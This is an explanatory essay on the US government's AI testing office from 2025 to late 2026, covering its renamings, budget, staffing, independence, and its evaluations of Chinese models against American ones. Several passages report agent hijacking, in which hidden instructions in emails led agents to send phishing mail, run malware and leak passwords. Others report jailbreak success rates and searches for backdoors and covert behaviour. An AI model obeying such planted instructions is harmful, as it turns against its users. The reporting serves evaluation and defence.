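The more serious objection is to Ball's long-term plan for the institute to help with testing across the economy. For example, if a hospital wants AI to update its health records, state rules may require a long report on the risks without explaining what a good result looks like. Ball thought the institute could publish guidelines and free software for building realistic tests, and perhaps pay for some tests itself, so that hospitals would know what they were buying and regulators could write clearer rules.

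One reader replied that focused organisations are more likely to succeed, and wanted existing regulators to pay for tests in their own industries, except in those critical to national security. This seems right for an office as small as US AISI. Ball wrote that most of its staff came from the part of the field worried about catastrophic risks, and they had no special knowledge of hospital paperwork. A much wider remit could have brought back the sprawl he disliked in Biden's idea of AI safety. It would also weaken his point about regulation, because once regulators write rules around an office's tests, companies have to care about those tests even if the office has no formal power.

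### From US AISI to CAISI

The administration kept the office and changed its name. Axios had reported that officials were planning to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and that a draft announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities. The name Lutnick announced on 3 June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), left out the word "safety".

Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", MeriTalk reported. The complaint was odd because US AISI could not limit anyone. But he also said that CAISI would make sure commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards", which sounds a lot like US AISI's old job.

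CAISI kept most of the old duties. It stayed inside NIST and remained the industry's main contact in the federal government. It would still sign voluntary agreements with AI companies, lead unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities, write guidelines, and work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

Its priorities did change. The tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list left out bias and discrimination, which Biden's October 2024 memorandum had included. It also left out watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. Kelly had made watermarking part of her plans in 2024, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

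China and other rivals got far more attention. CAISI had to assess adversaries' AI systems, find out how widely people were adopting foreign models, and look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in them. The announcement did not require it to look for covert behaviour in American models, although CAISI's general duty to test for security risks allowed this.

The office's international role changed most. Under Biden, it had worked with allied governments on shared approaches to AI safety. Lutnick's department wanted CAISI to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help the United States dominate international AI standards.

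## Federal testing of frontier models, July 2025 to late 2026

In July 2025 Trump's AI Action Plan required CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. The rest of its assignment largely repeated what Lutnick had announced in June. NIST wrote that Trump also wanted the office to work with American developers, but most of the test results CAISI has published since then are about Chinese models.

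### The first DeepSeek report

The first evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built the others privately with universities and other agencies.

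DeepSeek did worst on security. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow such instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords in a simulated environment. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. On software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

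Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking results are a good reason not to let a DeepSeek agent read your email. The claim that DeepSeek cost more was weaker, because it rested on one American model that was 35% cheaper on average for similar performance. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones, but that result depends a lot on who decides what is misleading.

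### How far behind was DeepSeek V4?

CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, estimated that DeepSeek's next big model was about eight months behind the frontier.

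The method comes from school testing. When many students answer many exam questions, you can estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treated models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so it has a 50% chance when ability equals difficulty. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures, then put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task.

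| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Moving software tools to another programming language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Fixing real software problems | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
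| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Estimated overall ability | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

These ability scores imply that on a task V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4's overall level was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own report made V4 look about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The disagreement is mostly about which tests to use. V4 was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on the first three tests in the table, none of which DeepSeek had reported. On the other three it was at most five points behind, and it was ahead in mathematics. Developers train their models towards famous public benchmarks, which may explain part of the gap. But the hacking challenges came from a public platform, so secrecy can't explain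 all of it, and V4 may have been worse at those skills.

CAISI sensibly chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. However, it gave equal weight to five subjects, and two of them (hacking and abstract reasoning) had only one benchmark each in this evaluation. V4 did badly on both. It showed almost no lag in mathematics, so the eight-month lag partly reflects CAISI's choice of weights. Outsiders can't check the private software test, though its secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

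The office also found that V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. The result was awkward for the department, whose secretary had boasted about American dominance seven months earlier, so its publication is some evidence that the testers could still report what they found.

### Mythos and the fight over who should test

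Demand for testing grew quickly in spring 2026, largely because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. UK AISI tested it on two simulated networks that an attacker has to break into step by step. Mythos completed both, and was the first model to complete the harder one, which it did in three of ten attempts.

CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and said it had renegotiated its older partnerships. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement then disappeared from the web. Cat Zakrzewski, a Washington Post reporter, attributed this to "sensitivities" in the White House Office of the National Cyber Director. In a dispute that one person described to the Post as a "knife fight", that office wanted a large new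 testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence, while Commerce officials wanted to keep the testing in their department.

Mowshowitz covered these events in May 2026, and they gave some support to his 2025 warning. He thought Mythos had surprised the government in large part because CAISI was a "severely underfunded" pilot programme. He wrote that the administration should have "solidified and skilled up the industry-friendly Commerce version" before the intelligence agencies began moving in.

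The complaint about funding is fair, but more money would not have removed all of the surprise. The better-funded British institute tested an early version of Mythos, and the version it tested later was substantially stronger. Even a well-run government test can be out of date a few weeks later if the developer keeps improving the model.

Mowshowitz declined to pick a side on who should run the tests, writing that there was "no safe play". He worried that intelligence agencies would use the job to gain leverage over rivals and would never give the power back. But Commerce seemed to him too worried about things like the business models of regional banks. Neil Chilson, a critic of AI regulation, firmly favored Commerce, citing the security agencies' history of opposing strong encryption and asking for back doors.

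Biden's 2024 division of labour between Commerce and the security agencies looks better than giving all the work to either. But it depends on the agencies sharing results, which is harder when they are fighting over who is in charge.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that gave much of the new work to the security agencies. Mingyan Liu describes the order in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A small group of national security officials designs classified tests of hacking ability, and a model that meets a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", early users such as critical infrastructure firms. Developers take part voluntarily.

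Liu mainly objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. She wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the tests. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because the order has none.

Hacking tests are worth keeping secret because developers could train on published ones and attackers could learn from them. Liu's proposal mostly accommodates this secrecy because the research centres already have secure facilities. The centres don't depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at standing up to the government.

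The order's classified tests also cover only hacking. Mowshowitz had complained in May that officials were treating Mythos as a one-off cyber problem and could not imagine similar shocks in other areas. The order fits that complaint quite well, although CAISI's list still included biological and chemical risks.

CAISI, a unit of the Commerce Department, lost its director while the agencies were working out the details. Chris Fall's resignation after roughly three months became public on 20 July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Two weeks later, the White House had finished the testing framework on time, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. By then AI agents had broken into real companies, so the public had more reason to want to know how the tests would work.

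The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). The argument for keeping test questions secret does not apply to the whole framework. The government could explain how companies take part, or what happens after a worrying result, without helping hackers.

### A second new name

The office changed its name again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's page of that name doesn't date the change, but it probably happened around 30 September, when NIST edited its general AI page, now called *Super intelligence*. NIST was still using "CAISI" on 17 July, and the press was using "CAISSI" by 12 October.

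The duties barely changed, except that NIST's list of them now has "SI" where it used to have "AI".

Whether the office can do those things well depends on its staff, access to models, independence and freedom to publish, which have not all changed in the same direction.

### Staff and money

Staffing is probably the weakest of the four. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. Fall replaced him and left in July. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November. The story also mentions other departures and calls the office "tiny", but gives no headcount. Without a headcount for 2025 or 2026, it is impossible to say how much smaller the team has become.

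The Associated Press put the American office's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies roughly $80 million for the British. Mowshowitz had used a figure of $15 million in May. By either figure, the American office has far less money than the British institute, even though most of the leading developers are American. Mowshowitz cited a proposal for $84 million, which would roughly match the British budget, and thought even that was too little. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the office more money and support.

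Even so, the July 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows that the remaining staff could do serious work. They ran the model on servers they rented, built private tests, and used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. NIST also gets outside help. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks, through a partnership with the office, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The partnership lets the office do more with a small budget, but Scale also sells services to AI developers, so the government needs enough experts of its own to check a partner's work.

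### Access to models

Federal testers' access to frontier models has improved a lot since the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The best evidence is in an appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). To measure the full capabilities of the American comparison models, CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had their system-level safeguards switched off and are not available to the public. Safeguards can make a model refuse a hacking task it knows how to do, so a tester without this access would underestimate the danger.

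Companies still grant access voluntarily, and people disagree about why. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government contracting, argued that they want federal business. CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration to support testing when agencies buy AI is some evidence for her view. Mowshowitz thought the companies accepted testing because it barely slowed them down, gave them useful information and goodwill, and helped them avoid stricter rules.

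Anthropic's case slightly supports Mowshowitz's view. A senior Pentagon official said in spring 2026 that the department would never again make a deal with the company, but by July CAISI was testing Mythos with reduced safeguards. Anthropic may still have wanted contracts with other parts of the government. If Mowshowitz is right, the government's access to models could shrink once testing starts to delay releases, which is when it would need that access most.

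Trump did not make testing compulsory after the agent break-ins. In September he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

### Independence

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, did not name them. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISSI six months earlier, so the White House was not simply taking staff from his department.

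A White House official said there had been coordination problems with Commerce, and that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made its AI decisions. This is plausible given the turf war that spring. The same month, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate the whole federal effort.

By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that political appointees would change or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out policy. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

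The office was never fully independent, because it always belonged to a department whose secretary serves the president. Lutnick put a political spin on its first DeepSeek report. But a politician exaggerating a finished report is different from one influencing it while staff are writing it. Informal reporting makes influence during the writing harder to detect, because there may be no written record of who asked for what. So far there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result.

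The GLM-5.2 assessment is mildly reassuring about the period before the move, because it included good news that a team that only wanted to embarrass China could have left out. CAISI wrote that publicly available attacks never hijacked the model, a big improvement on the DeepSeek models of 2025. It also reported that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits.

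### Publication

The Associated Press reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the office's reports on AI systems had suddenly stopped. Its statement that the office had stopped publishing its research is too strong if taken literally. NIST's list of the office's work includes an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, and guidance under the CAISSI name on preparing for incidents during training and testing. On 24 November, two weeks after the Associated Press story, the office released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much better people do at a task with a model's help. The public can comment until 22 February 2027.

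CAISI mostly does not publish its results for American models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May and has published only a handful. Guidance on how to run a good test is useful to other testers, but it does not show whether a particular model is dangerous. The British institute published its findings on Mythos, an American model, within months of testing it. CAISI's scores for Mythos came out in July as a comparison column in its report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. On a test of building exploits for the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Mythos scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, and GLM-5.2 21%.
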